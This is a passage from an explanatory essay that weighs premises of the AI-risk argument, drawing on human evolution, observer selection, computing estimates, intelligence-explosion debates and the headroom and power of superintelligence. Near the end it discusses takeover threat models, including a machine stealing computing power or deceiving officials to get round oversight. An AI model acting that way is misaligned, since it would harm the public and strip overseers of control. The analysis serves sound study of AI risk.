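Yudkowsky offered more detailed support for the premise in 2013, beginning with the size of the brain. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation lets a brain do the same work on 19%. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would keep the saving and the brain would shrink, much as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But the brains of human ancestors grew. So during that period, larger brains must have thought noticeably better, and better thinking must have helped their owners leave descendants. (Economists call the general pattern the Jevons paradox: making something more efficient can increase the total amount people spend on it.)

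He doubted that brain size was the main change. Strong selection can alter the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of *Homo*, had been enough to make a human, this would probably have happened sooner. He concluded that most of the improvement was in the brain's algorithms. He also noted that the transition did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the theory that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

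Yudkowsky acknowledged that this reasoning shows the direction of the returns but not how large they were. The returns may also have fallen recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. His argument against the importance of brain size is weaker than his argument that returns were substantial. Selection enlarges an organ quickly only if the extra tissue is useful enough to justify the energy it uses. On Henrich's account, a larger brain would not have met that condition until other people knew enough to be worth learning from. In that case, brains could have grown slowly even if their size mattered a great deal.

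### How quickly selection can build something new

Evolution might have done an enormous amount of design work in only a few million years if selection for intelligence became much stronger in that time, which is quite plausible. A contest between two humans is more likely to depend on their brains than a contest between two scorpions is, and the more human ancestors did with their brains, the more they would have competed on intelligence.

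Yudkowsky replied that selection, however strong, has to build complex machinery in sequence. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that already have gene A. Selection can't favour B until A is common, and it can't favour a gene C that depends on both until both are common. Many independent improvements can spread at once, but a mechanism whose parts depend on one another takes a long time to evolve. He thinks this explains why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and various small changes, instead of containing a complicated new organ.

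He used two standard formulas to show how slow the process is:

chance that a new helpful mutation spreads through the population = 2s

generations it takes to spread = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

Here s is the mutation's fitness advantage, so its carriers leave 1 + s times as many offspring as average, and N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance of spreading is 2 × 0.03, or 6%, so the mutation would have to arise about 17 times, on average, before one copy spread. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is about 13.12, so spreading takes 2 × 13.12 ÷ 0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years.

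| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread | Years to spread | Number that fit end to end in 2.8 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | about 130 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 | about 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 | 4 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a gene can start to help other genes before everyone carries it, and a suitable mutation may take a long time to appear. But the column still shows why many layers of new, interdependent mechanisms are unlikely to have evolved since the genus *Homo* began.

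The formulas put a much looser limit on the total number of changes, because thousands of independent changes could have spread at the same time. They therefore support the claim that evolution added no complex new mechanism to the ape brain, but they also allow for a very large number of adjustments.

Yudkowsky also used the formulas to argue that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it rose. If each new mutation had brought a far smaller advantage than the last, most would have died out and progress would have stalled. He allowed for one exception, in which early humans strongly preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer. A tiny mental improvement could then have brought a large reproductive advantage, so evolution could have continued quickly even as the improvements got smaller.

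### Whether engineers have an easier path

Even if natural selection produced human intelligence easily, engineers might find it hard to build. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because engineers can plan ahead and adopt improvements much faster than evolution can. Wheels are very efficient, but living things have evolved a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because evolution has to pass through intermediate forms and half a wheel is usually useless. An engineer can picture the whole wheel before making any of it. To illustrate the difference in speed, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a car industry in which each 2% improvement to an engine took a thousand generations to adopt and had only a 4% chance of being adopted at all.

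He concluded that engineers should find no stretch of the path harder than natural selection did, although selection had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. He then said that if people needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach the modern human level, because evolution took far longer to get to *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans.

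He acknowledged that this doesn't strictly follow. Engineers might find the early steps vastly easier than evolution did and the later ones only slightly easier, in which case the two stages could take them equally long. He considered this possible but unsupported. Anyone who could build *Homo erectus* would already have built a cortex, a cerebellum and a system for recognising objects, and he compared the remaining work to the icing on a cake.

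Developers never tested his prediction, because they did not build anything like *Homo erectus*. Language models could write essays and computer programs while robots were still much clumsier than cats, so AI did not progress from mouse to ape to human. If AI has no ape stage, the length of the step from ape to human is a poor guide to how much work remains. Shulman came closer in his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, where he suggested that mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI might give little warning before human-level AI arrived.

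### Looking for a switch in the genome

If a few key changes produced human intelligence, geneticists might hope to find them. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a single genetic change about 50,000 years ago gave people fully modern minds, which would explain why art and sophisticated tools seem to have become much more common around then. The best-known candidate was FOXP2, a gene that affects speech. Its protein differs in two places between humans and chimpanzees. But Neanderthals had the human form at both places, so these differences can't explain a change that happened only in modern humans.

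A more general test is possible, because a mutation that spread quickly to everyone would have carried the neighbouring stretch of DNA with it, and all living people would share a recent ancestor at that point in the genome. The geneticist David Reich has reported that, apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, he and his colleagues found no point in the genome where everyone shares an ancestor from roughly the last 300,000 years. This is strong evidence against the kind of recent switch Klein imagined. It doesn't rule out a decisive change a million years earlier, which would support Soares's argument equally well.

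Recent selection seems to have worked on many genes at once. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* introduces work by Reich and Ali Akbari, who used ancient DNA to argue that selection has sped up over the last 10,000 years. They found especially rapid change about 3,000 years ago in genes linked to traits ranging from immune function to intelligence. Yudkowsky had cited a similar claim from 2007, but he thought much of the change was in traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat.

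However, a large number of genetic changes does not imply that many separate insights are needed to build intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants affect human height, but making something taller is a simple idea. If many small mutations all enlarged the brain or extended its growth, an engineer could reproduce their combined effect by changing one number.

### The luck that observers cannot see

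The arguments so far assume that the history of life on Earth is a representative sample of what evolution usually does. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why it may not be. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Anyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on one of those planets, and will see that evolution succeeded there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only planets where observers evolved have anyone to study their history.

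Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not that hard. But people would find that intelligence had evolved no matter how hard it was, because without it they would not exist to ask. Because of this selection effect, people cannot tell from their existence alone whether evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck", which Chalmers listed among the things it might have needed.

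How much this damages the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. There are two main positions:

- According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all members of evolved civilisations.
- According to the self-indication assumption, people should also take the fact that they exist as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

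Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake in one of the rooms and later learn that it is one of the first ten.

| | Self-sampling | Self-sampling with self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | Heads and tails equally likely | Tails 100 times as likely |
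| After you learn that it is one of the first ten | Heads 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

On the self-sampling assumption, waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, because everyone wakes up whichever way it landed. Finding that your room is one of the first ten then favours heads by 100 to 1, since all the people would be in those rooms after heads and only 1% of them after tails. On the self-indication assumption, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The room number then cancels this out.

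The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution of intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption nearly guarantees that the extreme version of the objection is wrong, but it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because then most civilisations would have appeared earlier in their planets' history than ours did.

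The self-indication assumption is hard to be comfortable with because it settles whether intelligence evolves easily with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one. Under the self-sampling assumption, the existence of humans is not evidence either way, but the details of how and when they evolved are still evidence.

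### Hard steps and lockpickers

One such detail, noticed by the physicist Brandon Carter, is that humans took about four billion years to appear on a planet that will be habitable for only five or six billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he argued, humans would probably have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer, then on the few planets where it does evolve, it will mostly do so within the time available, as it did on Earth. There is no reason to expect the typical time to match a planet's lifetime, so Carter concluded that it is probably much longer and that intelligence is rare.

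Carter's model contains one or more hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that their expected time exceeds the time a planet has available. Hanson explains the consequences with a lockpicker who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails, but suppose you hear only about the successes. In one successful run that Shulman and Bostrom quote, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks are recognizable from their times, but the other three took about equally long, even though the last is a hundred times harder than the third. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long as these three in successful runs.

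How long evolution took over a hard step is therefore almost no evidence of how hard the step was. But the model predicts that hard steps will tend to be evenly spaced over the available time, with about as much time left after the last step as between steps. Among planets that complete n hard steps within their habitable period, the share that finish within a fraction f of it is fⁿ. Earth took about four-fifths of its period, with 1.1 billion years remaining. About 51% of successful planets would finish that early if there were three hard steps, 21% if there were seven, and about 1% if there were twenty. There were therefore probably no more than about seven.

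If those few steps were spread over four billion years, they were usually hundreds of millions of years apart. It is very unlikely that two occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one. Yudkowsky thought that the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was too short for even one hard step to be plausible. He is right if the step became possible only when ape-like ancestors existed. With five hard steps in Earth's history, evolution would have about a 1 in 200 chance of completing any particular one within six million years.

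Quick evolution is less clearly a sign that intelligence is easy to build if the step to human intelligence had been possible for a long time. Perhaps many mammals and birds over the past hundred million years could have made the same step, and one lineage finally did. Shulman's slides list a hard step between animals such as monkeys or crows and humans as one of the major remaining possibilities. The selection effect could therefore conceal a lucky step even late in the evolution of intelligence, but only one, and probably one that many earlier animals could also have made.

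The objection is more serious for the evolution of simple brains. The origins of life, complex cells and nervous systems are much older, and the intervals around them are long enough for hard steps to have occurred. Shulman points out that engineers could do without some of this luck, because they already have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life. Nervous systems are a greater concern, because if the first ones had, by extraordinary luck, a design that works well when enlarged, engineers would need to find an equally good one.

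The hard-steps model is now in dispute. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that complex cells, animals and humans each had to wait until the Earth's surface became habitable for them, and then evolved fairly quickly. Humans would then have appeared "on time", neither early nor late. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*, Mills says the framework shows how the necessary transitions "may not have been hard or unlikely" in the time available. This possibility removes Carter's reason for thinking intelligence rare, but it doesn't prove that intelligence is common. It would help the argument for AI somewhat, because a long wait for a suitable environment has little to do with how hard a brain is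 to design.

### Crows, elephants and octopuses

Traits that evolved more than once are better evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence appears in the observers' own ancestry. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the earliest nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not extraordinarily hard.

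They add that the octopus may be clever in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to law. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that later made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. The cases also aren't entirely independent. Some older studies suggest that the relative brain size of land animals hardly rose during the age of the dinosaurs and increased only after the extinction that ended it, so crows and elephants may have benefited from the same lucky accident as humans.

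No other species has reached the human level of intelligence. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that intelligence did not become harder to improve, because otherwise several species should have been close behind humans. By contrast, he noted, millions of species have poison, and none of them dominates the others. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that the first species to develop technology may prevent any others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. We should therefore expect to see no rivals whether the last step to human intelligence was easy or hard.

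### Estimates of the computing power needed

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck, engineers could in principle copy its method and evolve an AI on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and giving each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to cover other animals. They then asked what it would take to simulate all these neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. The answer depends heavily on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Multiplying out their figures gives these totals, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS):

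| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron with many compartments | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the lower end appears to be a thousand times too low for the figures they use. Correcting it strengthens their conclusion. The most powerful supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so a century of progress at that rate would not close the gap.

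Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that a programmer trying to evolve intelligence on a computer could save a lot of computation by selecting only for intelligence, since much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems. They could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they doubted that it would be enough to make the project feasible.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used a similar calculation, of about 10⁴¹ operations, as the most demanding of several "biological anchors" for forecasting when AI would arrive. Developers have since used far less computation. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a training run a thousand times larger would still use only about one five-trillionth of Cotra's figure. Evolution-based estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they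 set an upper limit on the computation needed for a very inefficient method that nobody needed to use.

The comparison is not evidence that intelligence was easy to find from scratch, because GPT-4 learned from an enormous quantity of text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. By training on that text, developers used the results of evolution's search and avoided repeating most of it.

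### How developers got there

The short-path premise was most useful against critics who expected programmers to need many centuries, and its defenders were right on that point. Systems that can do useful work in many fields arrived within about a decade of Soares's essay. Their development only partly fits his "relatively short list of key insights."

Today's AI did depend on some insights. Backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, became popular in the 1980s. The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, dates from 2017. Training a model to predict the next word taught it a surprising variety of skills, and rewarding it for good answers improved them further. A competent programmer can write the core of a small transformer in a few hundred lines of code. This is much closer to Soares's short list than to the hundreds of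 separately designed mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby would have expected engineers to need.

But the same ideas achieved little without scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had almost the same design as GPT-2 (2019) but more than a hundred times as many adjustable values. Given a few examples, it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not do at all. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but that increases in computing power had contributed even more to progress. The effects of methods and computing power are hard to separate completely, because some designs were valuable mainly for making good use of more hardware.

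The early writers mostly expected software to be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck, although he doubted that people would succeed by writing an AI's program directly and left machine learning open as a likelier route. In 2013, Yudkowsky called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI by extrapolating the growth of computing power, arguing that AI had always depended mostly on software. He allowed that adding vastly more hardware to a suitable design might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but saw very little way to estimate how likely that was.

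His view that better algorithms mattered more than bigger brains in human evolution had encouraged this emphasis on software. The success of larger language models makes the other reading of the same fossils more credible, in which human ancestors already had most of a good design and gained a great deal by enlarging it. It doesn't show that he was wrong about brains, since artificial networks differ from them in many ways. If the other reading is right, the speed of human evolution was evidence that capable AI might be feasible soon, but it was misleading about how much of the work would require new ideas.

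## Whether much greater intelligence is possible and would bring power

Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not how much further intelligence can go (the subject of the headroom premise) or how much control over the future greater intelligence would bring (the subject of the power premise).

### A species that got there first

Bostrom thinks that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled this niche because they got there first. Civilisation presumably requires some minimum of intelligence. Once a species reaches that minimum, knowledge can build up over centuries, while even a strongly favoured gene takes far longer to spread. The species will therefore have cities before selection can make it much cleverer, which is why people run an industrial civilisation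 with roughly the brains of hunter-gatherers.

Humans may still have been somewhat above the minimum intelligence needed for farming when they began it. If early humans lacked only a suitable climate or enough accumulated knowledge, their brains may have been capable of farming long before anyone did it. The argument is also much better evidence about the minimum than about how much intelligence is possible. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was probably close to the worst one that could fly, but nobody could have worked out from this how fast later aeroplanes would go.

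Yudkowsky gives two reasons to think the maximum possible intelligence is far above the human level. First, nobody knows of any reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just past that level. Second, people make mistakes that a well-designed reasoner would not. In the Wason selection task, for example, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the A and the 7, but most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4. Yudkowsky admits that no single study shows the human mind to be badly designed, and that his view is an impression from long familiarity with the research. Correcting all such mistakes might produce only an unusually careful person, so they are better evidence that some improvement is possible than that a great deal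 is.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky (2006) says that on a scale of intelligence running from an amoeba to a human, the whole range from a village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. He thinks people tend to picture the two near opposite ends of the scale because they compare people only with one another. If he is right, an AI that had reached the village idiot's level would be very close to Einstein's, and might get there before anyone had time to react.

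The scale has no units, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. It also covers only the range below humans, so it does not show how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's. Chess is a partial counterexample because machines took a long time to cross the range of human ability. A program beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, but Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until thirty years later.

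A short distance on the scale can also make a large practical difference. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere that John von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person, without a brain twice as large. If differences within the dot matter this much, a machine could be formidable without being very far outside it.

### The speed of neurons and circuits

Hardware can be compared more exactly. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's figures of about 200 Hz for the peak speed of a neuron and 2 GHz for a microprocessor, a ratio of ten million to one. Signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second in nerve fibres and at roughly half the speed of light in circuit boards, which is more than a million times faster.

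Yudkowsky focuses most on steps that must happen in sequence. If neurons fire about 100 times a second, anything a person does in one second takes at most 100 sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. He imagines humans talking continuously for 150,000 years and making one remark every five seconds, which comes to about 10¹² remarks, each able to build on the one before. A processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential operations in a day.

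But a single thought takes many operations. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that an AI graphics chip ticks about once per nanosecond but needs around 30 ticks to fetch data from its nearest memory cache and 200 to 350 to fetch it from the next. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more cautious comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, they argue, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it would do a century of human thinking in less than four days. They mean this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as an estimate of what simulating a neuron would take.

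Present systems are nowhere near this. A language model typically writes some tens of words per second, while a person speaks two or three. Human output is still very slow, however. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which each yes-or-no answer supplies one bit of information. Twenty answers can pick out one item from about a million. The player thinks of the item in a few seconds, so 20 bits in that time is a rate of 10 bits per second or less. Computers exchange billions of bits per second, although most of those bits involve much less thought than the player's choice.

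The brain may leave less room for improvement in its use of energy. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the energy the brain's wiring uses to send signals is within about a factor of ten of the minimum possible, given its layout. The brain seems to have evolved slow signals because fast ones would have used too much energy. Machines can use more. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Hardware can therefore improve on the brain, but much of that improvement depends on paying for more energy.

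Yudkowsky puts more weight on better algorithms than on speed. He says that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and points out that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons.

### Whether understanding has a ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think faster and remember more than people, but he denies that any mind could understand anything that people cannot. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" and argues that this kind of universality comes in a single jump. In one of his examples, tally marks soon become unmanageable, but a system with ten digits and place values can represent any whole number, and no other system can represent more.

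Deutsch's position resembles the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Egan's novel, and Yudkowsky's reply applies to both. Being able to carry out any computation on an endless paper tape doesn't give someone concepts she can think with. Number systems are also a less helpful example than they first seem, because place values cover all the whole numbers, but mathematicians had to add notation for fractions and later for the square root of −1. Deutsch could fairly answer that people made these additions. But their success can't show that every concept is within human reach, because people wouldn't know that a concept beyond their reach was missing.

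Yudkowsky thinks the best argument for a ceiling on the benefits of intelligence would be that physics offers only a limited number of useful possibilities, and that human-level minds can grasp nearly all of them. He finds no strong evidence for this.

The argument for AI risk can hold even if Deutsch is right. People in the eleventh century could in principle understand anything people can understand now, but a modern army would still have destroyed any of theirs, because it would have had the benefit of about a thousand more years of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones. A machine that could understand only what people can, but made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, would have a similar advantage.

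### How quickly improvement could feed on itself

An intelligence explosion requires Yudkowsky's multiplier k, the return on using intelligence to become more intelligent, to be well above one. He gives an argument for each range it could fall in:

- k could be below one because, for many problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the computing power spent. Suppose that a million units of work bring a gain of 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. Adding those 6 units to the next round's work raises the gain only to about 6.000003.
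- k could be slightly above one if AI joins the world economy and no single system contributes more than a small part of the total progress.
- k could be well above one because an AI could improve its own software, or run it on more computers, and each gain would make the next one easier to get. People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, so their history is a poor guide to this case.

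The time each gain takes matters as much as its size. The Chicago reactor's output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without those neutrons, k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

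Yudkowsky expects an AI to improve its software first, because rewriting code is much quicker than building a chip factory. Small, frequent gains can also add up to more than large, slow ones. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour would grow about 6,300-fold in a year if the gains kept compounding, far more than one that grows a hundredfold in the same time. He accepts that improvements to code will reach a ceiling, and the outcome could depend on whether the AI is already very capable when they do.

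### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that its intelligence would keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude. He says that a claim of such sustained growth is unusual and requires unusually strong evidence. A 1960 model extrapolated the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

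He expects AI to slow down for similar reasons. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. A process also tends to be held back by its slowest part:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (a + (1 − a) ÷ s)

Here a is the share of the original time spent on work that does not speed up, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. If a is one tenth, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

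Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

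Whether improvement is linear depends on the scale, however. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Someone who cares about winning contests could reasonably prefer to measure the odds, although this measure does not apply to the weather or oil reserves.

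Thorstad also examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design computers. Bostrom's argument depends on how much effort each improvement takes. The table shows why this matters, assuming that AI does all the research and that doubling its capability doubles the amount of research it can do.

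| Effort needed for each new doubling | Time each new doubling takes | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | Half as long | Hyperbolic, which reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Twice as much | The same | Exponential |
| Four times as much | Twice as long | Linear |

Bostrom used the top row. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He based the model on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and assumed that each doubling had taken roughly the same effort. But Thorstad shows that the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

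This is a good correction to Bostrom, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took only about 14% more effort than the last, which is much closer to the top row of the table than to the middle one. If AIs running on the improved chips had done the research, growth could have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find, provided that each doubling of the chips' power increased the amount of useful research by more than 14%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much useful research extra computing power can produce, and whether factories and experiments can keep up. We can't settle either question from the history of chips, because people did the research.

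### The evidence from AI research in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, so researchers can look for this feedback directly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same year that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for runaway growth.

These findings are evidence against the view that an explosion would begin as soon as AI could write good software. They are weaker evidence about what happens next, because a test for a twofold acceleration would miss a speed-up of 50%, and compounding growth looks modest at first. If each round of improvement raised the pace of research by 10%, the pace would take about eight rounds to double.

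A doubled pace of research would not prove that an explosion had begun, either. If AI made half of all research work almost instantaneous but never helped with the rest, research would become about twice as fast and then stay at that speed. Measuring whether the speed-up keeps growing from one generation of models to the next would be more informative.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to take off quickly, with perhaps only a narrow range of cases in between. Systems that speed up their developers' work without taking off seem either to fall in that range or to still depend on outside help. How long systems stay at this stage will be a fair test of his view.

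### The comparison with other species

A mind could be far more intelligent than any human and still have little power if power depended mainly on something other than intelligence. Yudkowsky (2006) argues that guns are themselves products of intelligence, and that someone who thinks intelligence is no match for a gun treats guns as if they "had grown on trees". Human ancestors had poor claws and teeth, and nobody comparing animals by those standards would have expected them to defeat lions and wolves. They did so by inventing weapons that had played no part in the contest before. A more intelligent opponent might similarly win by a method that people had not thought to guard against.

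Human dominance over other animals is persuasive evidence of what intelligence can eventually achieve, but less persuasive evidence of what a single machine could do soon. Humans became dominant over tens of thousands of years, as a large population that shared its knowledge, and a lone human without tools usually loses to a lion. People also build AI systems, decide what to train them on, and can study and restrict them while they are still weak. Other species had no such control over how humans developed and no comparable chance to protect themselves, but this chance will help people only if they notice the danger in time.

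A critic might also object that the cleverest people rarely hold the most power. Yudkowsky replies that persuasion, leadership and social skill depend on the brain as much as mathematics does, and that no chimpanzee becomes a chief executive. He is right that differences among people are too small to show what a much larger difference would do. But his reply assumes a machine that is superhuman at politics and strategy as well as at academic subjects. A machine that was brilliant only at mathematics would be much easier to control.

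Soares, writing for MIRI, thought it was clear that an AI could gain a decisive advantage, although he was less certain of this than of his other claims. He expected a machine that did science better or faster than people to gain this advantage either for itself or for its operators. Greater intelligence could therefore bring enormous power that people still controlled, so whether they would lose control also depends on the premise about goals.

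### Experiments, resources and permission

Thinking faster does not make cells divide faster or metal cool sooner. Soares doubts that this would hold a machine back much. Many experiments can be made quicker, he says, and he finds it hard to believe that a team of people running at a thousand times normal speed would fail to outperform an ordinary team. He is almost certainly right about that, but the size of the advantage depends on how much of the work consists of waiting. The formula for bottlenecks gives these results for a team that thinks a thousand times faster:

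| Share of the original time spent waiting for experiments | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

Yudkowsky accepts that the share of research time spent waiting varies greatly between fields. Mathematicians wait for almost nothing, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main limit, they would run it around the clock, as particle physicists do. This argument is not conclusive, because some experiments continue while the laboratory is empty. Cell cultures grow overnight, and patients in a drug trial take their medicine at home.

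His main example of how thought could overcome slow equipment was protein folding. He wrote in 2013 that if a machine could predict the shapes of proteins by reasoning alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold made great progress on that problem in 2020, but the nanotechnology he described did not follow. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a molecular factory, and AlphaFold was not a superintelligence, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that he underestimated the remaining steps. AlphaFold also learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about fifty years.

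A machine would need materials and electricity as well as knowledge, and for some time it would depend on people for both materials and electricity. Institutions would also slow it down. A company with an excellent new drug, for example, still needs a regulator's approval. These limits are weaker against a machine that breaks the law, which could steal computing power or deceive the officials whose approval it needed. But many people, companies and other machines might notice and resist.

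### What survives if growth is gradual

Gradual growth would most weaken the scenario in which one machine suddenly takes over. Thorstad argues that anyone who drops the assumption of rapid growth has to explain how AI would gain control when rivals have time to compete and people have time to respond. He thinks they must also show how ordinary abilities, such as hacking or making money, could lead to a permanent catastrophe. He notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of causing one.

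The headroom premise still holds if progress is slow, because slow progress can lead to much greater intelligence. The power premise holds in a different form, in which a large population of machines gradually does more of the thinking that runs the world. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, because training a model takes much more computing power than running it. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. The number of systems could therefore grow very fast even if each system's intelligence grew slowly.

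Yudkowsky adds that people might not share in the gains even if no single machine pulls ahead. AI systems could sell improvements to one another, but nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. People would be like the citizens of a country that can't receive outside investment and stays poor while its neighbours get rich. They might own the machines and live very well from them, but only as long as the machines, or whoever controlled them, respected people's property.

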